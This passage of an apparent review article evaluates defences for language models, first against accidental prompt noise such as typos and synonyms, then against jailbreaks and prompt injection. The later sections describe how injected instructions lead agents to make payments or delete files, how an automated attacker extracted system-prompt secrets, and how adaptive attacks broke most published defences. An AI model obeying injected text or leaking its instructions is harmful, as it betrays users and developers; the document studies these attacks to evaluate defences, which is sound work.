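Zheng and Saparov compared zero-shot chain of thought with few-shot chain of thought and few-shot least-to-most prompting, which splits a problem into smaller questions. All three methods ask for reasoning, so the comparison helps separate the effect of solved examples from that of reasoning, but it cannot show whether reasoning itself protects a model. Every prompt also told the model how to end its response, so differences in answer format are unlikely to explain the results.

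In their first experiment, the few-shot prompts had one clean example. These are the losses for GPT-3.5-Turbo on GSM8K, from the least affected prompting method to the most affected:

| Change to the question | Loss in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Typos | 3.4 to 4.4 points |
| A repeated sentence | 4.6 to 6.2 points |
| Synonyms | 9.7 to 12.2 points |

The ranges are narrow, so the clean example gave little or no protection. Zero-shot chain of thought was about as robust as the methods that included an example.

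The large loss from synonyms is partly due to poor substitutions. The program ignored context when it replaced words, which produced questions about earnings every "sidereal day" and about selling the "residue" of some eggs. Some of these questions no longer mean the same as the originals.

The second experiment tested their method of altering the examples to match the question. With typos excluded, GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy on GSM8K averaged 3.5 points higher with eight altered examples than with eight clean ones. The gains ranged from 1.1 to 11.4 points.

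Altered examples did not help with typos. Zheng and Saparov suggest that models have already seen so many typos in training that a few more in the prompt teach them nothing. This would make the method least useful for the most common user error. All the questions in the second experiment were perturbed, so it is unclear whether altered examples would harm accuracy on clean questions.

Few-shot prompts with altered examples often overtook zero-shot chain of thought, by up to 4.8 points. But that lead also includes the effect of having eight examples instead of none.

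### Training as the alternative

A model that responds equally well to every prompt would not need a defence. Sadrieh and Štefánik trained four models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others with unfamiliar tasks. They started from base models, which have learned to continue text but have had no training in following instructions. One version of each model saw a single template per training dataset, and others saw several. The scores below measure word overlap with the reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 100, and each cell gives the average over templates followed by the score on the worst template:

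| Model | Untrained, zero-shot | Untrained, four-shot | Trained on one template | Trained on several templates, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 9.3 / 2.5 | 45.7 / 29.6 | 51.4 / 30.8 | 55.4 / 40.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.4 / 19.1 | 66.0 / 46.9 | 63.4 / 41.6 | 66.8 / 48.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 5.1 / 3.0 | 19.2 / 5.6 | 47.9 / 21.0 | 53.1 / 31.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 / 2.4 | 37.5 / 21.1 | 63.9 / 51.9 | 64.2 / 45.8 |

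The zero-shot column is a very weak baseline. The untrained Llama models mostly failed to follow the requested format, so their scores are poor evidence of how a plain prompt would perform with a model that follows instructions. The four-shot prompt had an advantage over the trained models because its examples came from the test tasks and included the correct answers. Even so, it was competitive only with Qwen3-8B.

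Training on several templates raised the worst score for three models but lowered it for Llama 3.1 8B. With every training method, the gap between the best and worst template still averaged 40% to 57% of performance across the models. Training therefore reduces the need for a prompt-level defence but does not remove it, at least for models of up to 8 billion parameters.

### Agreement and disagreement between the comparisons

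No single ranking covers all the methods. Batch Calibration did best on layout changes and self-denoising did best on damaged instructions, but none of these comparisons tested the two against each other. Calibration might also help with damaged instructions, since a damaged instruction affects every question in a batch. The three tasks that Agrawal and colleagues used would be suitable for testing this, because each has two fixed labels.

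The comparisons largely agree that ensembles make results steadier but do not reliably make them more accurate. Agrawal and colleagues did get more right answers with an ensemble, but they first put every prompt in it through a repair step, whereas Seleznyov and colleagues and Cao and colleagues combined unrepaired prompts.

Rewriting prompts helped when an attack program had damaged the instructions, but hurt when people had already checked the requests for fluency. The rewriting instructions also differed. Agrawal and colleagues told the model to restore the original and protected the answer labels, while Cao and colleagues let it change the request freely. A developer should therefore test a repair step on clean prompts before applying it to every prompt.

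The evidence on solved examples also seems to conflict. PromptRobust found lower drop rates for few-shot than for zero-shot prompts, whereas Zheng and Saparov found that a clean example gave little protection. The results probably differ because PromptRobust damaged the instruction, while Zheng and Saparov damaged the question.

For training on varied prompts, the difference in results comes mostly from the baseline and the perturbation. Seleznyov and colleagues started with models that already followed instructions, changed details such as separators and capital letters, and used a two-shot prompt as the baseline. Sadrieh and Štefánik started with base models, used templates that differed in wording and structure, and compared training on several templates with training on one. Their models had much more to learn from the extra templates. Both comparisons found that training with an explicit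 penalty for inconsistent outputs seldom beat training on varied prompts alone.

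## Whether a gain carries over to other perturbations and newer models

A defence that beats the plain prompt in a test may not help users who make different mistakes or use a different model. *Transfer* is the extent to which a gain survives such a change. A defence transfers to other perturbations if it helps with kinds its developers did not prepare it for, and to other models if it helps models they did not use to write or tune it. Gains can disappear outside the original test conditions. For example, Batch Calibration fell behind its baseline once one answer became much more common than the others.

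### One generator for the examples and the test

GPT-4o generated both the perturbed examples used to create RoP's correction instructions and the perturbed test questions, following the same description of each perturbation. Good results on such a test show that the defence can correct new examples of the same perturbations. They don't show that it works on other perturbations, because the test contains none. Nor do they show that it works with other models, unless the researchers also change the model that answers the questions.

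The errors GPT-4o introduces may also follow patterns that real mistakes lack. Mu and colleagues give examples such as "tmies", "wlil" and "tehm", where only the middle letters are shuffled. If GPT-4o usually shuffles words this way, the model will learn that pattern from the correction examples, but people also leave letters out, hit neighbouring keys and run words together.

GPT-4o's alterations may be unusually mild too. Its instructions include the correct answer and require the altered question to be reasonable and understandable to people, which helps preserve the meaning. Random typos are not constrained this way. On AQUA, GPT-4o lost only 0.4 points to character errors it had generated itself. When Zhu, Zhang and colleagues used a program to alter one letter in every tenth word, GPT-4o lost 4 points on GSM8K to wrong keys and 18 to swapped letters. The benchmarks differ and the second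 test had only 100 questions, so the generator is just one possible explanation for the larger losses.

Mu and colleagues altered one, four or seven characters per question, and RoP raised accuracy at every level of damage. But all three levels used a familiar kind of perturbation, so the result doesn't show whether RoP would help against an unfamiliar one.

### Holding back whole kinds of perturbation

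A better test withholds entire kinds of perturbation while the researchers build the defence:

1. They sort the perturbations into families, keeping close relatives such as shuffled letters and look-alike characters together.
2. They withhold one family and use the others to write the defence's instructions and examples.
3. They test the defence on the withheld family and on clean questions. The damage should come from another source, such as a different program or a collection of real typing errors.
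4. They repeat the procedure with each family withheld in turn.

The test also needs a plain prompt and a matched defence, meaning one built with examples of the withheld family. The share of the matched defence's gain that transfers is

transferred share = (*P*(withheld) − *P*(plain)) / (*P*(matched) − *P*(plain))

where each *P* is accuracy on the withheld family. If the plain prompt scores 60%, the matched defence 70% and the defence built without that family 63%, the transferred share is 3/10, or 30%. The ratio is unreliable when the matched defence has only a small lead, so the three accuracies should appear next to it.

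RoP would be easy to test in a similar way, because it has five correction instructions and five perturbations. Using every instruction on every perturbation would give 25 results, but Mu and colleagues report only the five in which the instruction matches the perturbation. The other 20 would show how well RoP performs when a developer guesses the type of error wrongly.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues come closest to such a test. They applied the same repair methods to two kinds of typo, wrong keys ("expkains") and swapped letters ("meltde"). The answering model was Llama 3.1 8B, and the benchmarks were GSM8K and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. These are the changes in accuracy, in points, calculated from the published shares of the loss that each method recovered:

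| Method | BoolQ, wrong keys | BoolQ, swapped letters | GSM8K, wrong keys | GSM8K, swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spell-checker | +3 | −1 | +2 | −4 |
| Prompt that alerts the model to noise | −15 | −8 | −4 | −7 |
| Repair by the answering model | −60 | −62 | +8 | 0 |
| Repair by Llama 3.3 70B | +8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No method helped in more than two of the four tests. The spell-checker helped with wrong keys but hurt with swapped letters. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues attribute the harm to corrections that are real words but not the intended ones. Each test had 100 questions, and the spell-checker's gains and losses were only one to four questions, which could easily be due to chance.

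The drop of about 60 points on BoolQ is far too large for that. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues report that the model rewrote parts of the passage that the question depended on. This probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because accuracy fell to 13%, well below the 50% or so expected from guessing on yes-or-no questions. Presumably many outputs contained no readable answer. The same repair method gained eight points on GSM8K with the same kind of typo, so its benefit did not carry over even between two tasks.

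### RoP's smaller lead on newer models

Mu and colleagues repeated the AQUA experiment with GPT-4o and two small OpenAI models that reason before answering, o1-mini and o3-mini, as the answering models. The table compares RoP's lead over the plain prompt with the accuracy the plain prompt lost to each perturbation, both in points. Results for the newer models are averages over all three.

| Perturbation | Plain prompt's loss, GPT-3.5-Turbo | RoP's lead, GPT-3.5-Turbo | Plain prompt's loss, newer models | RoP's lead, newer models |
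|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character errors | 16.1 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Look-alike characters | 21.7 | 17.7 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Reordered words | 14.6 | 6.3 | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| Homophones | 17.7 | 8.3 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| Irrelevant statements | 16.9 | 5.1 | 5.4 | 2.5 |

Averaged over the perturbations, RoP's lead over the plain prompt shrank from 8.5 points to 2.4 with the newer models, but the plain prompt's loss from the perturbations shrank more, from 17.4 points to 2.4. RoP's lead shrank because the newer models already handled most of the damage with the plain prompt, which left little to recover, not because its repairs got worse.

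RoP scored 84.4% on reordered words, above the plain prompt's clean accuracy of 82.8%. Repairing every question perfectly would only return the plain prompt to 82.8%, so the extra accuracy must come from the guidance instruction or from chance. RoP's average lead on the newer models therefore doesn't show that it repaired every question perfectly, even though that lead equals the average loss.

The averages don't show that the plain prompt beat RoP in three of the 15 combinations of model and perturbation: o3-mini with character errors (84.6% to 84.3%), o1-mini with irrelevant statements (80.7% to 80.3%), and o1-mini with look-alike characters (87.8% to 85.4%). The two tied for o3-mini with homophones. RoP lost the first two by one question and the third by six, so sampling error could explain all three losses. RoP's largest lead was 7.1 points, for GPT-4o with irrelevant statements.

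A smaller loss also makes the side effects of a defence more important. Suppose that a repair step recovers a share *r* of the plain prompt's loss *L*, but spoils a share *s* of the answers that the plain prompt gets right under perturbation. Its lead is then

lead = *r* × *L* − *s* × *P*₀

where *P*₀ is the plain prompt's perturbed accuracy. Take a defence that recovers half the loss and spoils 2% of the right answers. With GPT-3.5-Turbo's average loss of 17.4 points and perturbed accuracy of 56.6%, it would lead by 7.6 points. With the newer models' 2.4 points and 80.4%, it would trail by 0.4. The same defence would go from useful to slightly harmful without changing at all.

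Automatically written instructions can also work well with one model and poorly with another. On questions with irrelevant statements, Automatic Prompt Engineer scored 72.4% with GPT-4o, slightly above the plain prompt. It scored 48.0% with o1-mini and 50.8% with o3-mini, each about 30 points below the plain prompt. RoP uses the same procedure to write its guidance instructions and had no comparable drop, but a developer who changes models should still retest the prompt.

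These results tell us more about whether RoP's procedure transfers than about whether a finished prompt does. Mu and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the instructions in this experiment too, and they do not state whether it wrote new ones for each model. GPT-4o also introduced the typos, so when it was the model being tested, it answered questions containing its own errors.

### Elaborate prompts on reasoning models

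Plain prompts have also become harder to beat on clean questions. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) compared three prompts on eight reasoning models, using 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. The minimal prompt asked for the answer. The structured prompt cast the model as an instructor with a perfect score and told it to identify premises and eliminate wrong options. The constrained prompt allowed only the letter of the answer.

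| Model | Minimal | Structured | Letter only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 97.8% | 98.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 57.9% | 56.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2% | 61.7% | 62.7% |

None of the eight models showed a significant difference in overall accuracy. A significance test can miss a real difference, so Ku also ran equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out differences of more than 2 points. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 passed all of these tests. The two distilled models, which are small models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, passed none because their scores were too noisy.

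The best models had almost no room to improve, since GPT-5 missed only about a dozen questions with the minimal prompt. But the structured prompt brought no clear gain even to the distilled models, which had plenty of room. A smaller test would have been misleading. On one official exam of 77 questions, the distilled Llama model scored 53.2% with the minimal prompt and 70.1% with the letter-only prompt, a gap that disappeared on the larger set.

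Turning off the reasoning phase of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 lowered accuracy by up to 8 points, so these models' own reasoning contributes more than a prescribed method does. Shuffling the answer options had no meaningful effect, so a defence against reordered options would have nothing to fix. But Ku did not add typos or irrelevant text, so the experiment doesn't show how a defence would perform on questions that contain them.

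### How sensitive newer models remain

Romanou and colleagues provide the broadest comparison of old and new models. For each group of changes, they took the loss from the most damaging change on each of six multiple-choice benchmarks and averaged the six losses. These are the results in points, for two open models and two commercial ones:

| Change | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 32B | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | Claude Opus 4.5 |
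|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | 9.4 | 7.5 | 9.3 | 6.5 |
| Extra symbols or line breaks around the prompt | 21.6 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| Added text, such as a persona | 14.8 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| Paraphrases | 0.0 | 0.5 | 5.7 | 0.4 |

Symbols and line breaks that lower Llama 3.1 8B's score by more than 20 points barely affect the commercial models. These models handle word-level changes only slightly better than Llama does, and GPT-5 loses as many points as Llama. GPT-5 is also the only one of the four models that loses much to paraphrases. Chain-of-thought prompting helped Claude Opus 4.5 only slightly, reducing its average loss under three word-level changes from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

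GPT-5.4 is also clearly vulnerable to typos. With reasoning off, it lost an average of 9.3 points to wrong keys, more than the 8.0 points that the older GPT-4o lost. It lost 5.0 points to swapped letters with reasoning off and 8.7 with it on. These tests used only 100 questions per benchmark, so the small differences between models are uncertain.

Some of these losses have nothing to do with robustness, because the program could also damage numbers. Swapping the digits of "24", for example, produces "42", which changes the correct answer. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues examined GSM8K questions that four open models had answered correctly before the letters were swapped. After the swaps, the models got 77% of the questions with a damaged number wrong, compared with 33% of the others. No defence can recover a number if the question contains no trace of the original. GPT-5.4's fall from 97% to 82%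 on GSM8K with swapped letters probably includes such cases, but altered numbers are a much less likely cause of its fall from 88% to 77% on BoolQ with wrong keys.

With instructions too, the harm depends on which part is altered. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are All Prompt Components Value-Neutral?*, divided prompts into parts such as the role, the task directive, the output format and the examples, and altered one part at a time. In their opening example, inserting stray symbols into the directive caused failures in about 30% of cases, compared with 7% to 10% for the other parts. Across five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, changes to meaning did more harm than changes to form.

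That last result is less surprising than it sounds, because the changes included deleting words or a whole part of the prompt, which can remove information the model needs. Zheng and colleagues also kept only the 20% of altered prompts whose perplexity had risen most, so their success rates come from unusually disruptive prompts and are weak evidence about ordinary mistakes.

Some recent papers test older models. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three medical models on 100 medical exam questions. GPT-3.5's rate of valid responses fell from 99.2% to 96.1% when medical terms were replaced with supposed synonyms, and to 94.2% when the sentence structure changed. However, a valid response can still be incorrect, and one substitution replaced "auscultation" (listening to the body) with "stethoscope", which is not a synonym. These results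 are therefore poor evidence of how models released in 2026 handle rewording that preserves meaning.

*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) put a typo in every second, third or fourth word of legal questions. All three models tested generally became less accurate, some more than others. The sample was small, and few users make that many mistakes.

### Two explanations for the shrinking margin

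One explanation is that defences against accidental noise are becoming unnecessary. RoP's results support this: the plain prompt's average loss on AQUA was more than 80% smaller on the newer models than on GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 also varied little between prompt formats. Qin and colleagues measured sensitivity to the prompt template in 50 open models and found that larger models and models trained to follow instructions were less sensitive, which makes a plain prompt a stronger baseline for them.

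Even some changes to the question now reduce accuracy only slightly. In tests by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B scored 91% to 94% on GSM8K questions containing homophones or the kind of character errors that text-scanning software makes, compared with 95% on clean questions. RoP's tests include similar perturbations.

The other explanation is that easy perturbations no longer lower accuracy much, while harder ones still do. Swapped letters lowered the same Llama model's accuracy to 79%, though altered numbers may account for part of the drop. Real prompts can also contain several kinds of damage at once. When Romanou and colleagues applied pairs of changes to prompts for Qwen3 8B, the worst combinations lowered its accuracy on MMLU by about 45 points. The survey *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) argues that sensitivity has moved to other parts of the interaction, such as the order of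 turns in a conversation, the requested output format and the available tools. This is plausible, but the tests discussed here cannot confirm it because they use single questions.

The two explanations are compatible because they rely on different perturbations. For strong models, there is now little reason to use a defence against unusual layouts or look-alike characters. Typos still lower these models' scores by several points, so a defence against them could be worthwhile.

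But a prompt may not be able to recover the remaining loss. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues tried repair methods that were unreliable, and only small open models answered the repaired questions. Mu and colleagues tested a more elaborate repair on newer models, but the typos they used lowered those models' accuracy only slightly. A more informative experiment would run RoP on GPT-5.4 with randomly placed typos that leave the numbers intact, using a correction instruction written without examples of such typos. If accuracy with the plain prompt again fell by about 9 points, the loss would be large enough for a useful defence to show a clear lead.

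## When the perturbation comes from an attacker

A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to break its own rules, for example by explaining how to make a weapon. The user is the attacker, and the right response is usually a refusal.

A *prompt injection* is a hostile instruction hidden in text, such as an email or a web page, that a model reads while working for a user. It is most dangerous for agents, programs that let a model use tools, because the model may follow the instruction and make a payment or delete a file. The user's request is legitimate, so the agent should ignore the injected instruction and still finish the task.

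### The undefended model and the worst case

The baseline here is the undefended model, which is the same model with the same task and tools but without the protective text, filter or extra training. It still has some protection, because developers train most models to refuse harmful requests. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) gave 100 jailbreak prompts, mostly from public sources, to six open models with no added defence, and four refused all of them. A defence tested only on those four models could have an attack success rate of 0% without contributing anything.

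A model can also look safe because it is too weak to do what the attacker wants. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks for agents. Published injection attacks succeeded in 33.3% of cases against undefended Qwen3-4B and 13.5% against undefended Llama 3.1 8B. But Llama completed fewer ordinary tasks (48.5%, compared with 61.9% for Qwen), so its lower attack success rate may partly reflect lower ability.

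An attacker chooses the input and can reuse whatever works, so a claim that a defence stops attacks has to hold in the worst case, not just on average. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that a defence should be tested against an attacker who knows the defence, as Carlini and colleagues also recommend, and who has plenty of computing power. One successful attack is enough to prove that a defence can fail, but a defence that withstands one attack may still fail against another.

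The attack success rate also depends on the number of attempts, so it is hard to interpret without that number, just as a worst-prompt score is hard to interpret without the number of prompts. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks: 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The reported rate rises more slowly, probably because some test scenarios are much harder to attack than others.

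### Twelve defences against revised attacks

Static tests often overstate how well a defence works, because their attacks cannot adapt to it and because developers may have used the same attacks, or similar ones, to build it. Similarly, GPT-4o generated both RoP's correction examples and its test questions.

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences with attacks that they adapted to each one. Most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. These are some of the results:

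| Defence | Method | Adaptive attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text so that the model can tell the user's instructions from outside text | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an automatically optimised protective prompt | 96% and 98% (two attacks) |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore injected instructions | 96% |
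| PromptGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Compares two runs of the agent | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the defence |

The first three are prompt-level defences. AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, so the static test was almost no help in predicting the later result.

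Nasr and colleagues checked every successful attack by hand, because an automated attack may find text that exploits flaws in the scorer rather than in the model. They also held a competition with more than 500 participants. Together, the participants succeeded in every one of a selected set of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. A defence that withstands an automated attack may therefore fail against people.

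The rates are not a fair ranking of the defences because the benchmarks and attacks differed. PIGuard's 71% may reflect a harder test rather than a better detector. Nasr and colleagues also placed no tight limit on computing power, so their results show that attackers can break these defences but not how much computing power they would need. That amount may matter to a developer whose product offers little to steal.

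### What a subset of 40 can show

He and colleagues compared static and adaptive attacks within one study. Their own defence, RETA, trains a model to check before each action whether the action follows from the user's request. It is not a prompt-level defence, but the comparison includes Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. The static test had 420 attacked cases. The adaptive test used six automated attacks on only 40 cases, because running them on all 420 would have been too expensive. These are the average attack success rates for Qwen3-4B:

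| Defence | Static attacks, 420 cases | Adaptive attacks, 40 cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% |
| Spotlighting | 29.1% | 28.3% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 17.1% | 16.3% |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 27.9% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% |
| DataSentinel | 23.4% | 27.9% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 20.8% |
| MetaSecAlign | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| RETA | 2.9% | 2.9% |

For each defence, He and colleagues compared the most successful static attack with the most successful adaptive attack. The success rate, averaged over the defences, rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive attacks on Qwen, and by 11.5 points on Llama.

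Adaptation may not explain the whole rise. He and colleagues chose the 40 cases because an older attack had already worked on the undefended model, so they were probably easier to attack than the full 420. The highest of several rates also tends to be too high by chance, and more so with 40 cases than with 420. Running the static attacks on the same 40 cases would show how much of the rise comes from adaptation.

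It is fairer to compare each defence with the undefended model in the same column, since both faced the same cases. PIGuard removed about 90% of the successful static attacks but none of the successful adaptive ones. Case selection cannot explain that, because the undefended model faced the same 40 cases. Prompt Sandwiching roughly halved the attack success rate in both tests. This looks better than the result of Nasr and colleagues, but it is an average over six attacks, including weak ones that an attacker would not choose.

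Forty cases are enough to show a large effect. The strongest attack on RETA succeeded in 3 of the 40 cases, compared with 23 for the same kind of attack with no defence. The 95% Wilson intervals are 3% to 20% and 42% to 71%, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

Forty cases are not enough to establish a low failure rate. In the study by He and colleagues, RETA kept the success rate of every attack in the sample below 10%, but the interval for the strongest attack reaches 20%. Small differences between defences are also uncertain. With Llama, attacks succeeded in 9 of 240 runs against RETA and 12 of 240 against MetaSecAlign, but the 240 runs use the same 40 cases six times each. The cases are not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate how often attacks would succeed in ordinary use. The study also had no human attackers.

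### Secrets in a system prompt

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested protection against a much narrower kind of harm, the leaking of secrets. The researchers put three secrets, including an access token, into a system prompt, the developer's instructions that users do not see. An automated attacker tried to extract them by writing to the chatbot, with ten attacks per round and feedback after each round. The study covered nine configurations, including one with no defence, and more than 20,000 attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its safety filters off, served as both attacker and defender.

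A score of 0.3 for each leaked secret, plus small amounts for the bot's name and for copied instructions, measured the severity of a leak. In the first 25 rounds, only the undefended model leaked everything. Deep and colleagues then continued until a response scored at least 0.9 or 500 rounds had passed:

| Defence | Round with a score of at least 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Screening of the user's input | 39 |
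| Instructions never to reveal credentials | 49 |
| Markers around the user's input | 84 |
| Priority levels for instructions | 247 |
| Security rules before and after the input | 277 |
| Output filter | None in 500 |
| All of these combined | None in 500 |

All four defences that relied on the model to protect itself failed, and so did the input screening. A short test would not have shown this. With security rules placed before and after the input, only 0.4% of attacks over 25 rounds caused a leak, and the highest score was 0.05, but the score reached 0.95 by round 277. Each defence had only one such campaign, so the difference between rounds 247 and 277 means little.

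The output filter is ordinary application code that blocks a response containing text from the system prompt. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks. (They describe six runs of 5,000 attacks each, which would make 30,000, so the smaller figure may cover only one of the two configurations with a filter.)

This result is less informative than the number of attacks suggests. The filter and the scorer both look for exact strings, so the filter blocks nearly everything the scorer would count as a leak. A paraphrased or encoded secret could pass the filter and still score zero, as Deep and colleagues acknowledge. The attacker received no credit for such leaks either, so it had little reason to pursue them. The test shows that exact copies did not get out, which one could largely predict from the filter's code, but it does not show that the secrets were safe from other kinds of leak.

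The claim that every model-reliant defence broke also needs qualifying, because combining defences helped considerably against this attacker. When Deep and colleagues combined all the defences except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks caused a leak, but the highest score was 0.1, too low to include even one secret.

An output filter suits secrets that the developer can list in advance. It cannot recognise every harmful explanation, and it does not stop an agent from sending money to the wrong account without printing a secret. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, a security testing company that the paper recommends, so an independent replication would be valuable.

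For agents, the closest equivalent is a program that checks each action against fixed rules before it takes effect. Narisetty and colleagues tested one such program, Progent, with a small open model on AgentDojo. It lowered the average success rate of static attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and a hand-written adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. An attacker can always fall back on the static attacks, so the 2.6% mainly shows that this adaptive attack was weak. Narisetty and colleagues call their result a single small-scale data point and leave stronger attacks for later work.

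### When the defended model does worse

Pratap and colleagues tested five defences on their 100 single-message jailbreaks. SmoothLLM makes random character changes in ten copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote over the responses. Semantic Smoothing does much the same with seven reworded copies. Self-Denoised Smoothing masks words and votes, like the SelfDenoise method of Zhang and colleagues. Erase-and-Check deletes parts of the prompt and screens what remains, and a perplexity filter blocks improbable text. These are the attack success rates for four of the six models, in percent:

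| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Semantic Smoothing | Self-Denoised Smoothing | Erase-and-Check | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 24 | 38 | 32 | 36 | 20 | 11 |
| Granite 4.1 | 56 | 49 | 62.5 | 28 | 43 | 52 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 4 | 1.5 | 0 | 11 | 1.2 |
| Gemma 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 |

In 11 of the 30 combinations of model and defence, the defended model did worse than the undefended one. For the methods that change the prompt, a plausible reason is that most were designed for attacks that depend on unusual strings of characters, but these jailbreaks are fluent text. Pratap and colleagues suggest that random character changes can also weaken a model's refusals by making the request look less like those it learned to refuse.

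They emphasise Phi-4's rise from 24% to 38% with SmoothLLM (p ≈ 0.03), but state that they did not correct for the 30 comparisons. With Holm's correction, this rise would not be significant, but Granite's fall from 56% to 28% with Self-Denoised Smoothing would be. The tests were also unpaired, although every condition used the same prompts.

DeepSeek's rise from 0 to 11 successes with Erase-and-Check has an exact p-value of about 0.0007, which makes it stronger statistical evidence than the Phi-4 result. But as the paper describes them, Erase-and-Check and the perplexity filter only block a prompt or let it through, so neither should be able to cause a jailbreak. Five of the 11 worse results come from these two methods, so something else may have changed between the runs, such as the model's random sampling, the implementation or the judge's decisions. Running the undefended models twice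 would show how much the rates vary without any defence. This matters especially for Phi-4, because all its comparisons share one baseline run. If that run's 24% was unusually low, every defence would look worse than it is.

A language model judged whether each attack had succeeded, and three people checked a subset of its verdicts. Pratap and colleagues do not report the judge's error rate, so readers cannot correct the attack success rates for its mistakes. The judge found no successes among 400 responses from the four most resistant undefended models, which suggests that it rarely mistakes an ordinary refusal for a jailbreak. It may make more mistakes on the odd responses that garbled prompts produce.

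The sixth defence monitored conversations in which the attacker spread a request over four turns. Attacks succeeded in 42.1% of 6,000 conversations, and the monitor raised an alarm in only 12.1% of the successful ones. The paper compares the 42.1% with the undefended rate of 13.3% for single messages, but notes that the two rates are not comparable. Without an undefended run on the same conversations, the monitor's effect is unknown.

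### Completed tasks, refusals and cost

A system that refuses everything has a perfect attack success rate. Suppose that a service receives 10,000 requests, of which ten are hostile:

| | Undefended | Refuses everything | Selective defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 40% | 0% | 8% |
| Harmless requests completed | 80% | 0% | 78% |
| Expected number of successful attacks | 4 | 0 | 0.8 |
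| Expected number of completed harmless requests | 7,992 | 0 | 7,792 |

Refusing everything prevents four attacks at the cost of the entire service. The selective defence prevents 3.2 attacks and loses about 200 harmless requests, or 62 for each attack prevented. It is worthwhile if a successful attack does more harm than 62 failed requests, leaving aside the running costs. In general, if *h* is the hostile share of requests, *A* the attack success rate and *B* the share of harmless requests completed, the break-even number is

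[(1 − *h*) × (*B*₀ − *B*₁)] / [*h* × (*A*₀ − *A*₁)]

where 0 marks the undefended model and 1 the defended one. The hostile share can change, because attackers who find a weakness will probably return to it.

He and colleagues measured both sides of this trade-off. These are their results for Qwen3-4B with static attacks and with clean tasks:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | User's task completed under attack | Clean tasks completed |
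|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 25.5% | 63.9% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 37.7% | 54.6% |
| MetaSecAlign | 3.5% | 58.5% | 64.9% |
| RETA | 2.9% | 59.2% | 60.8% |

PromptGuard lowered the attack success rate by 23 points, but the agent's completion rate on users' tasks under attack also fell by 19 points. Blocking a document removes the hostile instruction along with any information the user needed. Testing on clean tasks alone would not have revealed this loss.

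RETA has the best results under static attack in this table. Across 240 runs of the adaptive test, attacks succeeded 7 times against RETA and 30 times against MetaSecAlign, but the agent completed about 134 of the users' tasks with RETA, compared with 166 with MetaSecAlign. He and colleagues found that RETA sometimes rejected information it needed because that information came from an untrusted source. Which defence is better depends on how much harm a successful attack does compared with an unfinished task.

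Showing that a defence leaves ordinary performance intact also takes a large sample. With only 97 clean tasks, RETA's loss of 1.1 points amounts to a single task. By Wang's rule of thumb, the 95% interval extends about 10 points either side of that difference, so a substantial loss remains possible.

A chatbot also needs a test of *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests. The most useful test questions are harmless but sound harmful, such as how to kill weeds or how a historical poisoning happened. Pratap and colleagues did not run such a test. They report that their monitor raised false alarms in 15.1% of conversations without a successful jailbreak, but those conversations were failed attacks, not harmless requests. Deep and colleagues did not test ordinary use either. The bot's name counted towards their leak score, which stayed at zero with the output filter, so the filter may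 prevent the bot from telling users its name.

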